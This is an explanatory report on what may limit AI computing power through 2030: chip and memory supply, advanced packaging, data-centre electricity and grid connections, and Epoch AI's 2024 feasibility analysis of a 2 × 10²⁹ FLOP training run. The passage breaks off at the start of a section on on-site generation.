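# Limits on AI Computing Power to 2030: Electricity, Chips, Memory, Construction and the Missing Question of Finance

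## What does it mean for something to limit AI compute?

In the AI industry, compute means the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which work together by the tens of thousands in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Training with more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and AI companies want more chips than they can get. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much compute the industry could have by 2030 and what would limit it. They usually consider electricity, chips, memory and the construction of data centres. Money may also be a limit, but most of the forecasts leave it out.

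### From silicon wafer to grid connection

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but own no factories that could make them. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). (Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases of chips, data centres and AI models.) TSMC prints the circuits on a logic wafer, a silicon disc that it then cuts into computing dies. The finest patterns require an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Huawei's chips, roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate supply chain because US export controls cut the company off from TSMC.

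A die is useful only if data reaches it quickly enough, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC joins the die and memory using a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS. The parts lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

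The finished chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. It goes into a server with ordinary processors, storage and network links, and the server goes into a rack. Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site for OpenAI that takes $32 billion of construction and equipment, a few thousand workers and around two years to build. The developers planned to power it with gas turbines at the site first, then connect to the grid as its electricity use grew.

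Most of the owners at this end of the chain are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training runs are measured in total FLOP and chips in FLOP per second, so the size of a run is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At that speed, 100,000 of them would finish the run in a month, but real clusters take longer because they operate well below their rated speed.

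Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit comes from specification sheets and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for running a model rather than training it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a November 2026 result in which capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times.

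Data centres usually have their size in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt of IT capacity means that the computers can draw a gigawatt; cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI has estimated the steps from chip to whole facility, at peak load, for a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Applied to a chip of 1,000 watts they give:

| Level | Factor | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | – | 1,000 |
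| Server, with its other processors and links | 1.53 | 1,530 |
| All IT equipment, with network switches | 1.14 | 1,744 |
| Whole facility, with cooling and losses | 1.4 | 2,442 |

A gigawatt of IT capacity would thus run about 570,000 such chips and need about 1.4 GW from the grid or from on-site generators. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a ratio of total power to IT power of about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners unless there is better evidence about the site.

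The amount of compute per gigawatt varies between data centres and rises as chips improve. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the largest IT capacity of any AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, with 1,037 megawatts and compute equivalent to 818,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has less power, at 946 megawatts, but more compute, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. Leading chips do roughly 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, so if the compute that the industry adds grows 2.5 times a year, the power it adds has to grow only about 1.8 times.

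### One training run, the stock, and what a year adds

A forecast for 2030 may concern a single training run, all the compute in existence, or the amount that suppliers add in a year. These quantities differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. The stock was therefore about 6.7 million H100e at the start of 2025, and suppliers added about 13.3 million during the year. The Grok 4 training run used 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the year-end total.

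If additions stay at 13.3 million a year, the stock still rises by two thirds in the next year, to 33 million, and by 40 per cent the year after. If additions instead grow 2.5 times, the stock reaches 53 million after one year. A shortage of factory capacity limits additions directly, so growth in the stock slows only gradually. The compute used in a single run can grow faster than both for some years, because it starts as such a small share of the stock.

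The factor of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI, which reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about that much each year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when buyers rushed for the H100 after the release of ChatGPT, the annual growth factor was roughly six. There are hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. More recently, however, shipments of Google's TPU chips through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to an estimated 2 million H100e according to Epoch AI, more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

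The world had roughly 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, starts from this figure, and Epoch AI reaches the same one by adding up the rated power of all AI chips sold to the end of 2025 and multiplying by 2.5. The figure therefore covers total facility power, and the IT capacity within it is closer to 21 GW. It also assumes that every chip sold was already running at full load. If chips go into operation one quarter after they are sold, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A lag of two quarters lowers that to about 12 million.

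The total has grown a good deal since. In late November 2026 the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW in total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the database covered 44 per cent of global AI compute in September, when it had 86 sites. Dividing 19.6 GW by that share gives a world total of about 45 GW. This is a rough guess, because the share is of compute rather than power and has probably risen with the ten extra sites.

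The frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, use an estimated half or less of the AI computing power in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The total is 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation; with the longer lag the share would be about half. The ranges around these estimates are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and uses such as recommendation systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the three labs outside Google and Meta, together account for between 20 and 30 per cent of the computing power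 in operation.

That leaves the labs room to grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production. A limit on the world total could therefore take several years to constrain the largest training runs.

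### The scarcest input and the price of a shortage

Supply-chain forecasts generally treat the inputs to compute as a recipe. Each working chip needs so much logic wafer, so much packaging, so much memory and so much powered space in a data centre, and the scarcest of these sets the number of chips:

$$N = \min\left(\frac{L}{l}, \frac{K}{k}, \frac{M}{m}, \frac{E}{e}\right)$$

The capital letters stand for the year's supply of logic, packaging, memory and powered space, and the small letters for the amount of each that one chip needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is enough logic for 14 million chips, packaging for 12 million, memory for 10 million and powered space for 13 million. The industry gets 10 million chips because memory is the binding constraint, and more of any other input would add nothing. Raising memory output by 30 per cent, enough for 13 million chips, would raise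 the total only to 12 million, because packaging would then be the binding constraint. Epoch AI makes the same point when it writes that chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link".

An economist would object that none of these quantities is fixed. When memory runs short, its price rises. Memory makers then build more, buyers outside AI drop out, designers look for ways to use less of it, and some demand for compute disappears. On this view, a shortage makes chips more expensive to add rather than setting a fixed limit, and the industry stops adding them when the next one costs more than it is worth to anybody.

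There is good evidence for the mechanism. In 2024 and 2025 the four largest US chip designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They had few other buyers to outbid in packaging and HBM, where Epoch AI estimates that they took over 90 per cent of each, by value, in 2025. More supply had to come from new capacity, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for it, including SK Hynix's production lines and the EUV machines for them. Ostrovsky (2026) makes a similar argument about electricity in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Energy costs little compared with the hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Where grid connections are scarce it can buy gas turbines, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122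 days.

High prices have not ended the memory shortage. So far they have affected who gets memory more than how much is produced. In May 2026 all three suppliers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the bottleneck was expected to last through 2027. By that May the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent within the year.

### Why lead times matter for 2030

Both pictures can be right, depending on how far away the forecast date is. An input's lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. If the lead time is longer than the time left before the forecast date, no price will change the supply on that date, and the minimum is the right model. If it is much shorter, the economist's picture is right.

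The four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 are long enough to build large data centres, but only if construction starts early enough. The large sites that Epoch AI follows by satellite take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A company that noticed a shortage of data centres in 2027 could build more by the end of 2030, except at the slowest sites, but if it noticed only in 2029 it would have to match the fastest. Europe 2031 more cautiously assumes that if Europe decided in 2026 to build much more, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031.

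Lead times also add up along the chain. Before a new factory can supply extra memory stacks, the maker has to build and equip it, and the toolmakers may have to expand first. TSMC then has to package the memory with a die, and the buyer has to install the chip. Data-centre builders can work at the same time as the factories, so the total delay depends on the longest path rather than the sum of all lead times. The firms at the start of that path must also commit years ahead, based on guesses about demand that may be too low.

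For 2030, it is fair to assume that the scarcest input limits AI compute when the inputs depend on new chip and memory factories and the machines inside them. The assumption is less accurate for grid connections, as long as data centers can buy turbines to generate their own power. It would be much less useful in a forecast for 2035.

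## How did Epoch AI work out what training run would be possible by 2030?

In August 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade and set the pattern for much of the later work on limits to compute. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth, starting from roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2's.

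Epoch AI examined four things that might stop the trend earlier: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up when very many chips work on one model. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, leaving aside whether anybody would pay for it. Each range it gave is meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. Several of its inputs are now well out of date, though some of the errors raise its estimates and others lower them.

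### The power that the run would need

Sevilla and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips over 72 days. They counted 1,700 watts for each 700-watt H100 to include servers, network, cooling and power losses, which came to 27 megawatts for the cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. On the same chips and in the same time, it would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations in 2023.

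The authors expected three changes to bring this down. Chips had been doing 28 per cent more computation per watt each year, which makes a factor of about 4 over six years. Developers would move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does twice as many operations for the same power. Training runs had also been getting 20 per cent longer each year, for a factor of 3 by 2030. A longer run saves no energy, but it spreads the work over more days, so a smaller cluster can do it. Together these give

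$$\frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \times 27\ \text{MW} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

which the authors rounded to 6 GW. At the time all the data centres in the United States consumed about 20 GW on average, and a very large aluminium smelter about 1 GW.

The hardware factor now looks too small, since the yearly gain of 40 per cent mentioned earlier would make it 7.5 over six years. Run length has also grown faster than Epoch AI assumed, by about 40 per cent a year since 2020. But Epoch AI later found an economic limit of around nine months, beyond which a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms. On current trends the largest runs will reach that limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Nine months is 3.75 times as long as Llama's 72 days, so a factor of 3 by 2030 was reasonable, but developers may reach it years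 earlier and then need more chips for any further growth. The move to 8-bit arithmetic also helps only once. Epoch AI left out 4-bit training because nobody had shown that it would be useful in practice.

With a factor of 7.5 for hardware and nine-month runs, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take only about 2.4 GW. But training compute is also growing faster, at fivefold a year since 2020 according to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Six years at that rate from Llama 3.1 would lead to about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which would take 7.5 GW by the same calculation. For *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body, worked with Epoch AI on a similar estimate. They expected the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, according to a summary by Epoch AI. The original estimate of 6 GW has therefore held up fairly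 well, partly because faster growth in training compute has offset the better chips.

### The power that one developer could get

To estimate the power supply, Sevilla and colleagues began with the average consumption of American data centres, a little over 20 GW. Data centres typically use 40 to 60 per cent of the power they could draw, so total capacity was around 40 GW. Utilities and analysts expected capacity to grow by about 15 per cent a year, reaching 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage accounted for about 37 GW of the 40 GW, and would need 60 GW by 2030 if they grew by 8 per cent a year. That would leave 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023.

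No single developer would get all of it. Google appeared to own the most AI chips in early 2024, about a third of the world's stock, and the authors assumed that the leading company would have a similar share of the power. They also assumed that it could put 80 per cent of its compute into one run. This came from a rule of thumb: if serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and this year's training takes four times as much, then four fifths of the total goes to training. The result is

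$$(90 - 60)\ \text{GW} \times 0.33 \times 0.8 \approx 8\ \text{GW}$$

which is slightly more than the 6 GW that the run would need.

The 30 GW for AI is total capacity minus what other uses take, so it depends heavily on how fast the total grows. If total capacity grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 15, it would reach 71 GW and leave 11 GW for AI. At 20 per cent, it would reach 119 GW and leave nearly 60 GW. Epoch AI thought anything from 10 to 30 per cent was achievable, so its interval for a single run was wide, from 2 to 45 GW.

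Based on company plans and statements by utilities, Epoch AI thought that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so an 8 GW training run would have to span several data centres. Training can be divided in this way because each site can process part of a batch of data, and the sites need to exchange updates to the model only when the batch is complete. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking all the main American hubs, where each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run has time for about 240 million such exchanges. With 60 million tokens in each batch (a token is a word or part of one), that would be enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The capacity of the links sets a tighter limit of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but companies can lay more fibre at a modest cost compared with the chips.

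Single sites are on course to reach the upper end of the range. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest data centre now has about 1 GW, and the record would pass 5 GW in 2028 at that pace. Epoch AI has also illustrated a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites, but it thinks developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

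AI's total power has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. It put US AI capacity in 2030 at 30 GW, and the whole world had about that much by the end of 2025. If the United States has two thirds of the roughly 45 GW estimated above for November 2026, it has already reached the 2030 figure. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) shows similarly rapid growth in an independent count, from 4.3 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2023 to about 21 GW in 2025.

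The American share of the total is hard to determine. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, reporting on the EPRI paper, gives about 5 GW in 2025 and possibly more than 50 GW by 2030. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with a world total of 30 GW a few months later, a large share of which was in the United States. The 2030 figure is less unusual, since Anthropic expected in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

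Epoch AI treated the forecasts of utilities and analysts as a ceiling because it was unsure how far the grid could expand. It noted that power plants waited about five years for a grid connection and that new transformers could take up to two years to arrive. These delays have not eased. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* gives a median wait of 55 months for a power plant. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts transformer deliveries at four or five years and reports that nearly half the American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Capacity has nevertheless grown well beyond the old forecasts, so the waiting times were a poor guide to total capacity.

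The 26 per cent share for one run, by contrast, looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned more, but it shares its chips among many uses. Labs also do not put four fifths of their compute into one run. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a round-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference (running finished models) nor training runs. This evidence covers only one company and one year, but it shows that practice can be far from the four-fifths rule of thumb. If the leading lab had 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and put half of it into its largest run, that run would get 7.5 per cent of the total. An 8 GW run would then require more than 100 GW of AI capacity rather than 30 GW. The leading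 labs' share is rising, as described earlier, so 7.5 per cent may be too low by 2030.

### The chips

Sevilla and colleagues expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. TSMC was raising its CoWoS output from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to a projected 33,000 or more a year later, and planned to increase it by 60 per cent a year through 2026. Growth forecasts for high-bandwidth memory ranged from 45 to 60 per cent a year. Logic wafers seemed plentiful by comparison, since two million H100s, the upper estimate for 2024, would use about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process. Sevilla and colleagues used these and similar figures to estimate that the number of AI dies would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year.

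Epoch AI also assumed that new chips would be 44 per cent faster each year. The compute produced annually would therefore grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year, and it would accumulate because old chips remain in use. Epoch AI then estimated the share that one developer could put into a run, assumed that the run would last two to nine months, and allowed for the time that chips spend waiting for data. The median estimate for a single run was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with an interval of 20 million to 400 million, or 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

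In training, an H100 achieves perhaps 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed, so a hundred million of them would finish 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months. The trend run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only 16 million for six months. The report also gives a separate figure of 100 million, which is how many the whole world would need if one lab could obtain a fifth of them for the trend run. As an upper bound, Epoch AI estimated that 1 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be possible if TSMC devoted all its most advanced capacity to AI chips until 2030.

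Production has so far grown 2.5 times a year, as reported earlier, which is somewhat above the middle of the projected range of 1.9 to 2.9. If one run gets 26 per cent of the world's compute, 100 million H100-equivalents for that run imply a stock of about 380 million. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 1.8 times a year for five years. It tripled in 2025, which makes the median look cautious. At a share of 7.5 per cent, the stock would have to reach 1.3 billion and grow 2.3 times a year, which leaves much less room for a slowdown at the factories.

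### Data and the latency wall

The data limit rests on Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a DeepMind model. Under this rule, a developer gets the best result from a given amount of compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a run on *D* tokens uses 6 × *D* × *D*/20, or 0.3*D*². Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which would support only 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The trend run needs about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video could fill the gap, but nobody knows how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to. Sevilla and colleagues' final estimate ranged from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, and from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. They left out text that AI models write for training other models, which might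 remove the limit but would take more compute. They also left out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and could exhaust the data with a tenth as much compute.

The latency wall is a limit on how large a training run can be finished in a given time. A model consists of layers that chips must work through in order, and each batch must wait for the one before it. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they must then spend time exchanging results. In one example with 300 million H100s, each batch requires eight matrix multiplications per layer, each taking at least 50 microseconds, so the largest run that could finish in nine months would be 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would allow larger runs, up to a point. After allowing for them, Epoch AI put the wall at 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP, well beyond the trend run.

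### How the model combines the uncertain inputs

For each input, Epoch AI chose a low, a middle and a high value, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and fitted a flexible curve called a metalog distribution through them. A computer then drew a value for every input and calculated the largest training run that each of the four limits allowed. For power, it used either a single campus or a network of sites limited by both electricity and bandwidth, whichever allowed the larger run. The smallest of the four limits set the largest possible run, and the computer repeated the calculation many times with new draws.

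The smallest limit sets the size of the largest possible run, so the estimate depends on whether high values of one input tend to occur with high values of another. Suppose that power and chips each have an even chance of allowing some very large run. Both allow it in 25 per cent of cases if the two are independent, but in about 34 per cent if their rank correlation is 0.5. Sevilla and colleagues assumed a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production. They modelled it with a Gaussian copula, which makes high draws of the two inputs tend to occur together without changing the range of either.

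Epoch AI chose 0.5 because it expected large investments in GPUs to come with large investments in power. A packaging plant in Taiwan and an American utility expand together because the same AI companies are paying, directly or indirectly, for both, not because one makes the other build faster. Some draws therefore represent a world with plenty of money and others a world with less. But money is not an input, so a user of the model cannot set a budget and see how the training run changes. Epoch AI also required every growth factor to be above 1, so no draw has data-centre power or chip production shrinking, as they might if lenders withdrew.

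When Epoch AI later projected how many large AI models developers would release by 2030, it made investment in the largest training run an explicit input, with a conservative and an aggressive case. *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 successor to the Sevilla report, also lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

Two more correlations seem to have the wrong sign. The authors linked longer training runs to faster growth in power and in chip production, with a correlation of 0.5 in both cases. But they explained that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce, which implies negative correlations. If the model uses the published signs, long runs tend to coincide with plentiful supply, which makes the range of possible runs wider than the explanation justifies.

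### Which limit was expected first

The limits, side by side, were as follows.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
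| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Sevilla and colleagues expected power to run short first and chips second. They were less sure of this order than the table suggests, because they also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production. The energy industry has many suppliers, and American companies added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. They thought suppliers should be able to add another 100 GW with three to five years' notice. Chip production is harder to expand because factories need scarce specialists and a great deal of capital, and most of the capacity for advanced packaging already went to AI.

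Epoch AI continued to rank power as the main constraint for a while. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI concluded in its 2025 study of AI supercomputers that companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run into power constraints. By December 2025, according to an Epoch AI summary, its researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. In 2026, suppliers had sold out of high-bandwidth memory, one of the two parts that Epoch AI had expected in 2024 to hold back chip production. Power may still become the tighter limit by 2030, but it has not been so far.

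Training runs have not grown steadily. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was about 13 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B and came out only a year later, but Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. OpenAI had stopped making each GPT roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment with the very large GPT-4.5, and calculates that GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to the pattern. If no developer has gone beyond Grok 4 by the end of 2026, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would require growth of about 4.5 times a year from then on.

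A shortage of hardware does not explain the pause. The forum analysis *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.11 million in its September ranking. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the site could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the size of Grok 4's, in just over three months. Developers may have trained much larger models without disclosing how much compute they used, or found better uses for the chips.

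## Can electricity be supplied fast enough?

AI could run short of power because there is too little energy over a year, too little generating capacity at the hours of highest demand, or no grid connection at a particular site when the chips arrive. Writers often treat these as one problem, although a remedy for one may not help with the others. In the United States, grid connections are the hardest of the three to get and annual energy is the easiest.

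### Energy, peak capacity and connections

The International Energy Agency projects that all the world's data centres, whether or not they run AI, will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw would be

$$\frac{950{,}000\ \text{GWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 108\ \text{GW}$$

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is an average of 47 GW by the same calculation. An average of 108 GW would require about 155 GW of capacity at the 70 per cent average load that EPRI assumes for AI.

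The projection now looks low. AI accounted for about 15 per cent of the 2024 total, so other data centres drew an average of 40 GW. If AI data centres have reached roughly 45 GW of capacity, as estimated earlier, and run at 70 per cent, they add over 30 GW to that. Data centres worldwide would then already be drawing more than 70 GW, with four years of the projection left.

AI uses a small share of the electricity that power stations generate. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for a few per cent of annual American consumption, compared with 12 per cent for air conditioning. American power stations have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW and an average output of about 460 GW. If AI capacity in the United States reached 50 GW and was used at 70 per cent on average, it would take about 8 per cent of that output.

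Spare energy in an average hour does not help meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. A grid operator needs enough plant for that peak, plus a reserve, and much of it stands idle for the rest of the year. Demand in Texas reached a record 91 GW on 22 July 2026, up from a previous record of 85.5 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. New power stations differ in how much they help at such times. Solar panels in Texas made midday power plentiful but did much less for the hours after sunset. Between December 2020 and September 2025 the highest solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 to 29.8 GW, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* in Works in Progress. Over about the same period, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 per cent of its value in the most expensive hour to 39 per cent.

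A region can have enough generating capacity at every hour and still be unable to supply a new data centre, because the local lines and substations cannot carry the extra load. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* puts the wait for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, at up to seven years.

### How much power AI would want

The white paper that EPRI wrote with Epoch AI in August 2025 is a forecast of demand. For the largest training run, it uses the same factors as Epoch AI's 2024 calculation, dividing the growth in training compute by the gains in hardware efficiency and run length. EPRI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 per cent a year, and that runs would get 10 to 20 per cent longer. The middle values give

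$$\frac{4.2}{1.42 \times 1.15} \approx 2.6$$

so the power for the largest run would grow 2.6 times a year. Drawing many random values from the three ranges gave an 80 per cent interval of 2.2 to 2.9. From about 100 megawatts in early 2025, that leads to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers, which PYMNTS reported on, extrapolated the size of the leading machine instead and got 9 GW for June 2030.

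The forecast grows faster than the historical rate of about 2.2 times a year mainly because EPRI expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. It conceded that developers might respond by using less compute instead of building larger clusters, which would slow the growth in power. Sites have so far kept ahead of the forecast. At 2.6 times a year, the largest run would need somewhat over 500 megawatts by late 2026, and the largest data centres already have about twice that. Developers have not disclosed a run that uses a whole site of this size.

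To estimate the total, EPRI started with 10 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2025, half of them in the United States, and applied several growth rates.

| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | World, 2030 | United States, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, less efficiency gains | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending keeps its 2025 growth | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
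| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of capital spending | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

EPRI concluded in a white paper that American AI capacity could exceed 50 GW by 2030. Its starting point was too low because it relied on a mid-2024 chip count and a RAND estimate for the beginning of 2025. If world capacity grows 64 per cent a year from the 30 GW in place at the end of 2025, it will reach about 217 GW at the end of 2029. EPRI's assumption that the United States has half of the total may also be too low, since the same white paper cites a dataset in which the country has 75 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters.

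EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much power, and said it was unclear whether even a 10 GW training run would be feasible by 2030.

### Where the waiting comes from

A developer who wants to connect a large data centre applies to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers then study whether the new load would overload any lines or make the grid unstable, and what the utility would have to build first. New transmission lines take years. NYU DRI puts the wait for transformers at four or five years, which can be as long as a power station waits for a connection.

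Developers have made the studies slower by applying for far more power than they will use. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimated that American utilities and grid operators had received requests for roughly a terawatt, more than twice the country's average consumption. Companies apply to several utilities because they do not know which will answer first. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68 per cent of them from applicants who did not control the land. Each speculative request lengthens the queue, which gives other developers a reason to apply in more places. In Texas, developers requested tens of gigawatts each month during 2025, while approvals over twelve months totalled barely more than 1 GW.

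Pandey and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. They point out that the big sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Good progress in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how easily a site planned today can connect.

Large gas power stations also take a long time to build. The most efficient kind, the combined-cycle plant, uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well. Lead times for large gas turbines are at a record high, and construction takes about two years after delivery. The scarcest parts are the ceramic cores and the blades, which manufacturers make from single crystals of nickel alloy to withstand the heat. China restricts exports of yttrium, one of the metals in the alloys.

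### Generating power at the site

The most common way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to put generators beside the data centre, run it on them until the connection arrives, and then keep them as backup. xAI powered its first Memphis cluster this way, using rented 16 MW turbines small enough for an ordinary lorry to carry. By the end of 2025 it had installed over 500 MW of generating capacity near its data centres. OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant in Texas in October 2025, the largest such order at the time. Meta's supplier in Ohio combined five types of turbine and engine in a single plant, apparently because it used whatever could be delivered in time.

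Pandey and colleagues gave these prices and waiting times for the smaller machines at the end of 2025:

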